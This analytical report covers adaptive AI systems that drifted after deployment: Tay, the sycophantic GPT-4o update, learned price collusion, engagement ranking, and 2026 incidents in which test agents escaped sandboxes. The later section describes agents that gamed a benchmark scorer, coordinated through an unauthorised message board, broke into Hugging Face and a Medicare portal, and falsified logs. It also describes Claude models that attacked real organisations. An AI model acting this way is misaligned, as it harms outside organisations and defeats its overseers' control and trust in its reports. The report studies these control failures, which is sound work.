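The experiments also don't show how often adaptation goes wrong in ordinary use. Researchers looking for a mechanism choose conditions likely to reveal it, such as thousands of answers that all contain insecure code, or tests that nobody can pass honestly. Few companies would knowingly train a customer-service model on data in which a quarter of the answers were bad. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had also become slightly incoherent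 or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. But companies may use faulty tests without knowing it, and if an agent saves lessons from thousands of customers, one of them will eventually praise it for a mistake. Estimating how often such errors lead to harm requires records from systems that have learned in use, including systems in which nothing went wrong.

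## What happened when deployed systems learned from users and markets

Researchers choose what a system learns from in an experiment, but a system that keeps learning after deployment learns from customers, competitors and pranksters. The company that deployed it may not find out what it learned until somebody complains.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an entertainment chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people, and would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft suspended the account about 16 hours after launch, by which time Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

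It is still unclear how much of this Tay had learned. Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to "repeat after me", which made it post whatever they wrote next. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that this function was a scripted rule left over from an open-source chatbot library. Microsoft has not confirmed this. If it is true, those tweets involved no adaptation, because repeating a sentence on request does not change how a program treats the next user. But the rule cannot explain why Tay, when asked whether the Holocaust had happened, answered that it was made up, since nobody had dictated those words. That answer could have come from other users' messages or from the public data on which Microsoft first trained Tay.

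Microsoft said in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay, but had made "a critical oversight" that a coordinated group of users exploited. It did not say what the oversight was. Tay gave safe, canned answers on a few sensitive subjects, but Fortune (2016) reported the day after the launch that Microsoft had apparently not set up automated filters on specific terms.

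Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute on average, so people could not have checked each one first, but an automatic filter could have. Engineers already knew about such filters. News reports in 2013 said that IBM had given its Watson system a swear filter after it picked up profanity from the website Urban Dictionary. A list of banned words would have missed Tay's answer about the Holocaust, which contained no banned words, but it would have stopped many of the other tweets. Microsoft could also have disabled the repeat function or started with a small group of users. In the five-way classification used earlier, Tay's case is a failure to implement controls.

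Microsoft had no trouble switching Tay off, although Dhar took Tay as a sign that adaptive machines are very hard to control. But on 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing, and it posted the same message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until staff took it down again.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

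OpenAI had retrained the model in a batch and tested it before release. In this kind of retraining, the model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with other changes, including some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

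An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while users' clicks score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer gets 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If they make up 40%, the honest answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Training favours the flattering answer once clicks make up more than a third of the total, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

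OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its offline tests, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In its safety tests, the company mostly looked for possible harm by malicious users. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their response was less reassuring than it appeared, because the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, and training had just made the model better at getting those.

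Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before its release, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was flattering users and supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the unwanted behaviour. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers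 wanted to avoid new faults.

Correction took about five days from first release to full rollback. That is quick for a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million users a week. Whether it was quick enough depends on the harm. Someone who got too much praise for a business plan could reconsider it the following week, but one bad conversation might seriously harm a person in a mental health crisis, and restoring the old model would not undo that.

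The model had clearly gone beyond its developer's intent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which states how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy. Users' intent is harder to establish, because many users clicked thumbs-up on agreeable answers but the public complaints also came from users. People may enjoy an agreeable answer without wanting an assistant that always agrees with them.

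The model's standing instructions may also have played a part. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them before and after the rollback, and had found changes that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on Sunday night as an emergency measure, so a difference between the two versions does not show that the earlier version caused the problem.

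OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the release. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and its own rules discouraged the behaviour. Such a test was therefore known and usable, so its absence was a failure to implement controls. OpenAI also overrode a control it did have when it went ahead despite its testers' unease. Hindsight makes that warning look stronger than it was, however, and a company that cancelled every release because a few testers felt uneasy might release very little.

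OpenAI then changed its release rules. It said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the measurements looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned to let users volunteer for early trials in some cases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The rule on impressions addresses the mistake of April 2025 most directly, but it is also the hardest to apply because someone has to decide how much unease justifies a delay.

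### Products that remember their users

OpenAI also reported that a user's saved memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. It gave no figures or examples.

Drift through memory would be harder to find than a fault in an update. A bad update reaches everyone within a day or two, so complaints arrive together and the company can compare them. Memory changes the product separately for each user. Suppose an assistant becomes too agreeable for one user in 50, and only after three months of conversations. A two-week trial would end before this happened. Even in a longer trial, the average over all users would barely change. In the laboratory, the customer-service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds behaved well for the first 60 rounds.

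A company could look for this kind of drift before release by giving its model long simulated histories and comparing its answers with those of the same model without memory. Researchers already do this in experiments. It would be slower than ordinary testing, and the simulated users would have to resemble real ones, including those who reward bad advice. If a problem appeared after release, the operator could switch off memory for everyone or delete the entries that caused it.

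### Pricing programs in a simulated market

Many sellers use software to set their prices, and some of it learns from past sales and competitors' prices. Economists have worried that such programs could learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether this could happen by putting learning programs in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020).

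In the simplest version, two programs sell competing products. In each period both choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each remembers only the last pair of prices, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every price in every situation, which makes 3,375 estimates. After each period it revises the estimate for the price it has just charged:

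new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much it values future profit. Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old estimate is 5, the period's profit is 0.3, and the best estimate in the new situation is 5.2. The new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. The price did slightly better than expected, so the program becomes a little more likely to charge it again. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

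Calvano and colleagues measured the sellers' profits on a scale from 0%, the profit under normal competition, to 100%, the profit the two sellers would make acting as a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the programs ended up between 70% and 90%. If competition would earn each seller $100 and monopoly $150, a result of 80% would mean each earned $140. Nobody had designed or told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

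Calvano and colleagues found that the programs had learned to punish price cuts, rather than simply failing to learn that a cut would win customers. When one program lowered its price, the other lowered its own for a limited time, and both then returned gradually to the high price. This made price cuts unprofitable. The researchers also tested conditions in which punishment could not work. When they reduced δ to 0.35, which gave future profit much less weight, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%. A gain of up to 12% could come merely from the limited list of available prices. Programs with no memory of earlier prices also made only modest gains.

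The main limit of the experiment is the time the programs took to learn. With settings in the middle of the range, they needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled. That would take 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour, and about 590 days for one that changed them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, however, and the researchers deliberately chose a simple, slow method of learning. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four. The programs learned to reach high prices unaided in the simulation, but this does not establish that they do so in real markets.

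### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records because Germany requires stations to disclose their prices, but they had no list of which stations used the software.

The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, lists four signs: how often the station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to local weather. If at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks, the researchers counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations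 met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Comparing these stations with the rest could be misleading, because a station that expects good business may be more willing to pay for new software, and its profits might have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would adopt it. They reasoned that a brand's head office may help its stations pay for new technology, whatever the local conditions. This method works only if head offices did nothing else at the same time that raised margins.

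Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by about 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. In an earlier working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated the rise at 28% in areas with two stations, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the margin had been 10 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

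One would expect this pattern if the software weakened competition. If it had only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. Once every station in an area had adopted the software, a station was more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This response resembles the punishment that the simulated programs learned.

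The evidence is indirect. The researchers could not see the software, so they could not tell whether competing stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that one outside developer's software was widely adopted in Germany. If competitors share a program that uses data from all of them, it could raise prices by coordinating the stations, without each station's software learning about the others by trial and error. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

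### Whose intent the pricing software exceeded

A station owner has little reason to complain about software that raises profits, which is what the developer sold it to do. The software did not clearly exceed the intent of either, unless the owner also wanted to compete fairly and would have objected to how it raised profits. The losses fell on drivers, who had no part in choosing the software.

The owners had probably not broken any law either. Competition authorities look mainly for communication between companies, and Clark and Ershov explain that a company that adopts pricing software on its own would not violate the competition laws of most countries, even if prices rise. The case is therefore hard to place among the five kinds, which all assume that a system has gone past a limit. The stations could have capped their own margins at any time, but they had no reason to.

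Known technical methods could help to enforce it. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs before sellers use them, by simulating a competitor's price cut and checking whether the program punishes it. They also point out that a program's rules are in its code, whereas collusion between people depends on plans that an investigator cannot see. This may be too optimistic for programs that learn, because the learning rule is easy to read but the strategy is spread over thousands of estimates in a table, or over the weights of a larger model. For these programs, a simulated price cut is more useful than reading the code because it tests what the program does. The regulator would have to repeat the test, since the program keeps learning after it has passed.

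Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use pricing programs as one example of a wider problem in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They argue that a system can match its specification perfectly and still make matters worse when it acts among other systems that adapt. They imagine restaurant booking agents that make false reservations to get their users a table, while restaurants' own agents respond by overbooking. Each agent does its job, but hundreds of people cannot get dinner while tables stand empty. A user who checked only her own agent might see nothing wrong. A booking platform could control the problem by limiting how many tables one account holds or by charging for cancellations, but no single user could solve it by improving her own agent.

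### What Twitter's ranking selected

Social media companies also train systems on what users do, which may differ from what users want. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or look at it for at least two minutes.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking system chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 regular Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the system chose for each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from,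 and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with the latest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
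| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings usually vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the latest tweets. Readers' preferences differed much less. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the system chose. For political tweets they preferred the plain list of latest tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking system made people spend more time on the site.

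The system therefore did what the company had trained it to do, but served its users less well on politics. Users could easily avoid it by switching to the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter could also have ranked tweets partly by what users said they wanted, though few users answer surveys or press buttons to say so. The problem looks more like a choice of objective than a loss of control. The audit covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the ranking was drifting further from users' wishes.

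Following users' stated wishes would create its own problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by how much that person wanted to see them, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it, and people weren't shown more from their own side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might get different results.

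This audit does not show that ranking for engagement produces polarisation, though Trivedi and colleagues cite it as evidence that it does. Participants reported how they felt immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may have faded. Milli and colleagues themselves cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, that found no significant effect of ranking on political polarisation. Those experiments could not measure whether ranking changes what people post. Such a change would be performative prediction, in which a system's output alters the data it later learns from.

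### What gets recorded

People noticed these systems at very different speeds, depending mostly on how visible the effects were.

| System | What it learned from | Who noticed | Time until people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Conversations on Twitter, in part | Twitter users and journalists | Hours |
| GPT-4o update | Users' clicks, among other signals | Users and OpenAI's staff | About three days |
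| Pricing software in Germany | Prices, sales and costs | Economists | About three years |
| Twitter's ranking | Replies, shares and viewing time | Outside researchers | Unclear |

Counts of reported incidents will tend to understate slow, harmful adaptation, because it can go unreported. Tay's tweets were public and shocking, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, lists them as incident 6. But a driver who pays €2 too much for petrol cannot tell that software is responsible, so nobody reports it. Economists found the software's effect on prices only because Germany had published years of detailed price data.

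Accounts of adaptive systems also tend to leave out successes. Before Tay, Microsoft had released a similar chatbot in China called XiaoIce. By Microsoft's count, some 40 million people were using it in March 2016, apparently without a major incident. A Santa Clara University comparison of the two chatbots quotes a newspaper report that millions of young people in China exchanged messages with XiaoIce every day. XiaoIce is far less well known outside China than Tay, but judging learning chatbots by Tay alone leaves out a much more widely used product. The comparison is imperfect, because XiaoIce ran in a different country on different platforms, and Microsoft has not published enough to show how much it learned from its users.

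Suppose companies retrain 1,000 products on user data in a year, ten of them start to behave badly, and eight of those failures become public. The public record could contain the same eight cases if companies had retrained only 20 products and ten had failed, although the failure rate would be 50% instead of 1%. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to count the retrained products that caused no trouble.

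OpenAI's history with GPT-4o provides a small part of such a count. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account of the sycophancy problem describes the rollback of only one. Five updates from a single company are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and the updates OpenAI didn't withdraw may still have had faults. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce even subtle updates, outsiders will be able to count the ones that cause no apparent problems.

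## What investigations of the 2026 agent incidents found

In 2026 several AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, although nobody had asked them to. Most of these agents were being tested on their hacking skill, with some safeguards switched off to show what the models could do. The companies kept detailed records of what the agents wrote and did, so investigators could examine which controls failed and why.

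### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on the research model.

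According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to keep them off the internet. They could still reach a shared service inside OpenAI's network, from which they installed software packages. From 8 July they exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one machine to having administrative control across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

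Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had used the shared service as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

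The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check their records to see whether they had used the specified flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not running the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's own report describes the motive more simply, as a search for solutions online.

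The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

Many agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended these runs but do not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Ending a run was therefore enough to stop an agent, but OpenAI did not yet know it had a reason to do so.

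### What training had rewarded

An evaluation measures a model without changing its weights, so the research model's habits came from its earlier training. To find out how they arose, OpenAI reviewed the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no function for this. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

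Such probing of systems outside the task became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. Agents sent each other unauthorised messages about as often at the end of a run as at the start, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the messaging began in legitimate training, where agents earned rewards for working together through an official tool, and carried over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

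These habits persisted after OpenAI tried to repair the damage. On 6 July it replaced the compromised package service with a clean copy, which erased the agents' messages. It kept the research model, which had been trained partly while an earlier message board and unintended internet access were available. Two days later, agents running on that model set up a new board by a different method.

The message board also gave agents a shared memory that nobody had approved. An agent that started on 11 July could read what others had discovered since 8 July. Some of this memory outlasted the agents that wrote it. On 19 July, agents on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Undoing this kind of adaptation required cleaning up the shared systems as well as withdrawing the model.

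OpenAI did not report training a comparison copy without the rewarded cheating, which weakens its evidence about training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that helps fill this gap. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had loopholes, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

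Like the earlier experiments in which cheating spread to other misconduct, this comparison makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible. But it cannot show how much of the July behaviour came from rewarded cheating and how much from training for persistence. A different company also ran the comparison on a different model, with another language model simulating the results of each action.

### Tasks that no model had solved

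ExploitGym gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

Many of these tasks were probably impossible. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that agents cannot exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. This is higher than OpenAI's 22%, but the two figures measure different things, since an agent may sometimes get the right answer by a route the task does not allow.

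Agents with unsolved tasks may have been more likely to join the message board partly because they ran for longer. An agent stops once it finishes an easy task, but it keeps working on an impossible one until its budget runs out. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. It had given some agents a much higher reasoning limit than its customers get, to measure the most the agents could do.

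Similar tasks had caused trouble in training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked documents, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. It tried to get around the restriction through the shared package service and failed. Four days later, another agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the service asking whether anyone else had it, which was the first message on the first board.

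Designers can include hard tasks in a test without creating this pressure by checking beforehand that each task has a solution, or by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports that it cannot find one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "Difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on at least three occasions before the agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

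| Date | What staff saw | What happened next | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the shared service through June | 46 |
| 27 June | An agent scanning the internal network, which staff traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | 14 |
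| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package service | Staff took the service offline, replaced it and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |

The alert of 27 June was harder to interpret at the time than it seems now, because staff who monitor a hacking test expect to see hacking and may take an alert about it as a sign that the test is working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company read the alert this way. But the responders had already found that the agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. A rule that any activity outside an agent's own sandbox stops the test would have ended it without anyone having to judge how dangerous the activity was.

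OpenAI responded quickly on 5 July, but it treated the problem as a set of flaws in one piece of software. It closed the flaws and reported the main one to the software's maker, then restarted tests with agents that had learned to look for such flaws. Staff had identified the message board eight days earlier. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response, who decided when to resume, did not know about the board at that point or did not appreciate its significance.

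OpenAI then missed the attack itself. On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker, OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected. An alert about OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July started the investigation that connected the two events the next day. By then nine days had passed since the break-in began, and the agents had needed only about three to get from the internet to Hugging Face's systems. The timing condition for control therefore failed by a wide margin in July, but stopping the tests after one of the earlier signals would easily have met it.

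OpenAI has since changed its rule and now expects staff on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this claim already knowing what the monitor had to find.

### Safeguards removed, missing and overcome

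For the test, OpenAI removed several safeguards that its products have: filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them. Removing the filters was reasonable, since nobody can measure a model's hacking skill while blocking its attempts to hack. The instructions and the second model would probably still have let the agents attack their assigned targets.

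These safeguards might also have prevented most of the harm. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also ran the reviewing model on some records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

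The 100-fold figure may describe OpenAI's best result, since the company says only that the rate "can" fall this much. OpenAI also names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another. The outside investigators did not check the figure. Even if attacks fell 100-fold, the harm might fall by less, because in July hundreds of agents could use what one agent had found.

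Other safeguards were missing because OpenAI had not yet built them or had not extended them to research. It monitored the reasoning of its staff's coding agents, but did much less of this for training and evaluation. It had given many research agents the same password for the package service, and it had no company-wide tool for stopping every run of a particular test. After the attack, it reported that all work with the research model's family had stopped by 23 July, but later found another version still in use on 29 July.

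Of the controls that were running, the sandbox was the main one the agents overcame. On 9 July OpenAI's network controls stopped one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then got out through the package service. OpenAI had blocked the known flaws in that service only days before, and the repair seemed to hold at first because three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. The agents then found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about.

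This sequence is the best evidence in the case that such agents can outpace repairs. But engineers can protect against a flaw without knowing about it. On 20 July OpenAI at first cut off all outgoing connections from the sandboxes, and it blocked the package service before removing it from the sandboxes altogether. Security engineers had long known how to do this. OpenAI explains that some research needed web pages or new packages, so cutting off access has a real drawback. For hacking tests, though, staff could probably have copied the necessary packages into each sandbox beforehand.

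### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They say they noted in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions.

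The investigators' agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled the warnings. The main evidence on these subjects comes from OpenAI itself. Its account of the missed warnings is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but its figures on how well its products' safeguards would have worked deserve more doubt because they reassure customers.

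The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. It had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific sign of this.

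The agents had also falsified evidence of their own actions in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total. OpenAI reported that no attempt at falsification it observed had affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in the records OpenAI gave them. All the cases they found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated scorer, not at human readers.

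### Anthropic's tests and an open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar events. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In each incident, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

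In the first three incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target and find a flag. The internet connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, so the models did not have to break out of anything to reach real systems. When they came across real systems, they at first treated them as part of the exercise.

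The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the systems were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a real public registry, where 15 systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had written early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026.
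- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Only the newest of the three models stopped, which Anthropic sees as a possible sign of progress. But each model faced a different situation, so the difference may come from the tests rather than the models. The newest model had also broken into a real system before it stopped.

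In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. The open connection supports this, as do Anthropic's admissions that it had not properly checked the connection beforehand or monitored the tests as they ran. The description fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it carried on after recognising that the company was real, which a mistaken belief cannot explain.

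A month later, Anthropic qualified its view, saying that the incidents were not only operational failures. It said the models had also interpreted evidence in a way that let them continue and had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks were part of the cause. In the spring it had stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automatic warnings as false alarms, so some bad tasks stayed in use too long.

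The same account describes a correction that worked. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to game its rewards. The company discarded the last three days of training by going back to an earlier copy of the model, then changed the tasks and resumed.

### Cases outside the two companies' hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not have to break out of an isolated environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to use a monitor that ends a run when the agent goes beyond them.

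An OpenAI agent that was not taking part in a hacking test had meanwhile broken into an Australian government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was asked to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get unpublished data from one agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public information. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, but the break-in clearly went beyond what the user intended.

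OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of past agent runs. It told the Australian agency 29 days later, by writing to an inbox for tips from the public. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, but it is not known whether its training made it more likely to break in.

Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, reported on 25 September that OpenAI was still trying to establish what its agents had done. That day, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. California's lawsuit alleges that another agent escaped during a training session on 20 September and that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in its tests. Infobae's headline presents the figure of 80 as an admission, but its article attributes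 it to the state's complaint, which a court has not yet tested.

### Sorting the cases

The table sorts control failures into the five categories, using the cases with enough detail to compare. The attack on Hugging Face has several rows because several controls failed.

| Case | Control that failed | Kind of case | Did learning contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Standing instructions and review of risky actions | Switched off for the test | Yes, on OpenAI's evidence from training |
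| Hugging Face | Monitoring of agents' reasoning during research | Not built for this use | Same |
| Hugging Face | Alerts and staff observations from May to July | Gave warnings that staff did not act on, or acted on only in part | Same |
| Hugging Face | Sandbox and network controls | Ran, and the agents got round them; disputed | Same |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Sealed test environment | Misconfigured | Suspected by Anthropic, not shown |
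| UK AI Security Institute's test | Limits on what the model did online | Unclear | Not shown |
| Medicare portal | Usual product safeguards | Absent; unclear whether removed or never added | Not shown |
| Escape alleged on 20 September | Unclear | Unclear | Not shown |

None of the incidents fits the remaining category, in which no known control would have worked. Even where the agents defeated the sandbox, OpenAI could have acted on the earlier warnings or removed the package service. Learning is best documented in the Hugging Face attack, but even there it did not make these other controls unusable.

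### Failed safeguards or lost control

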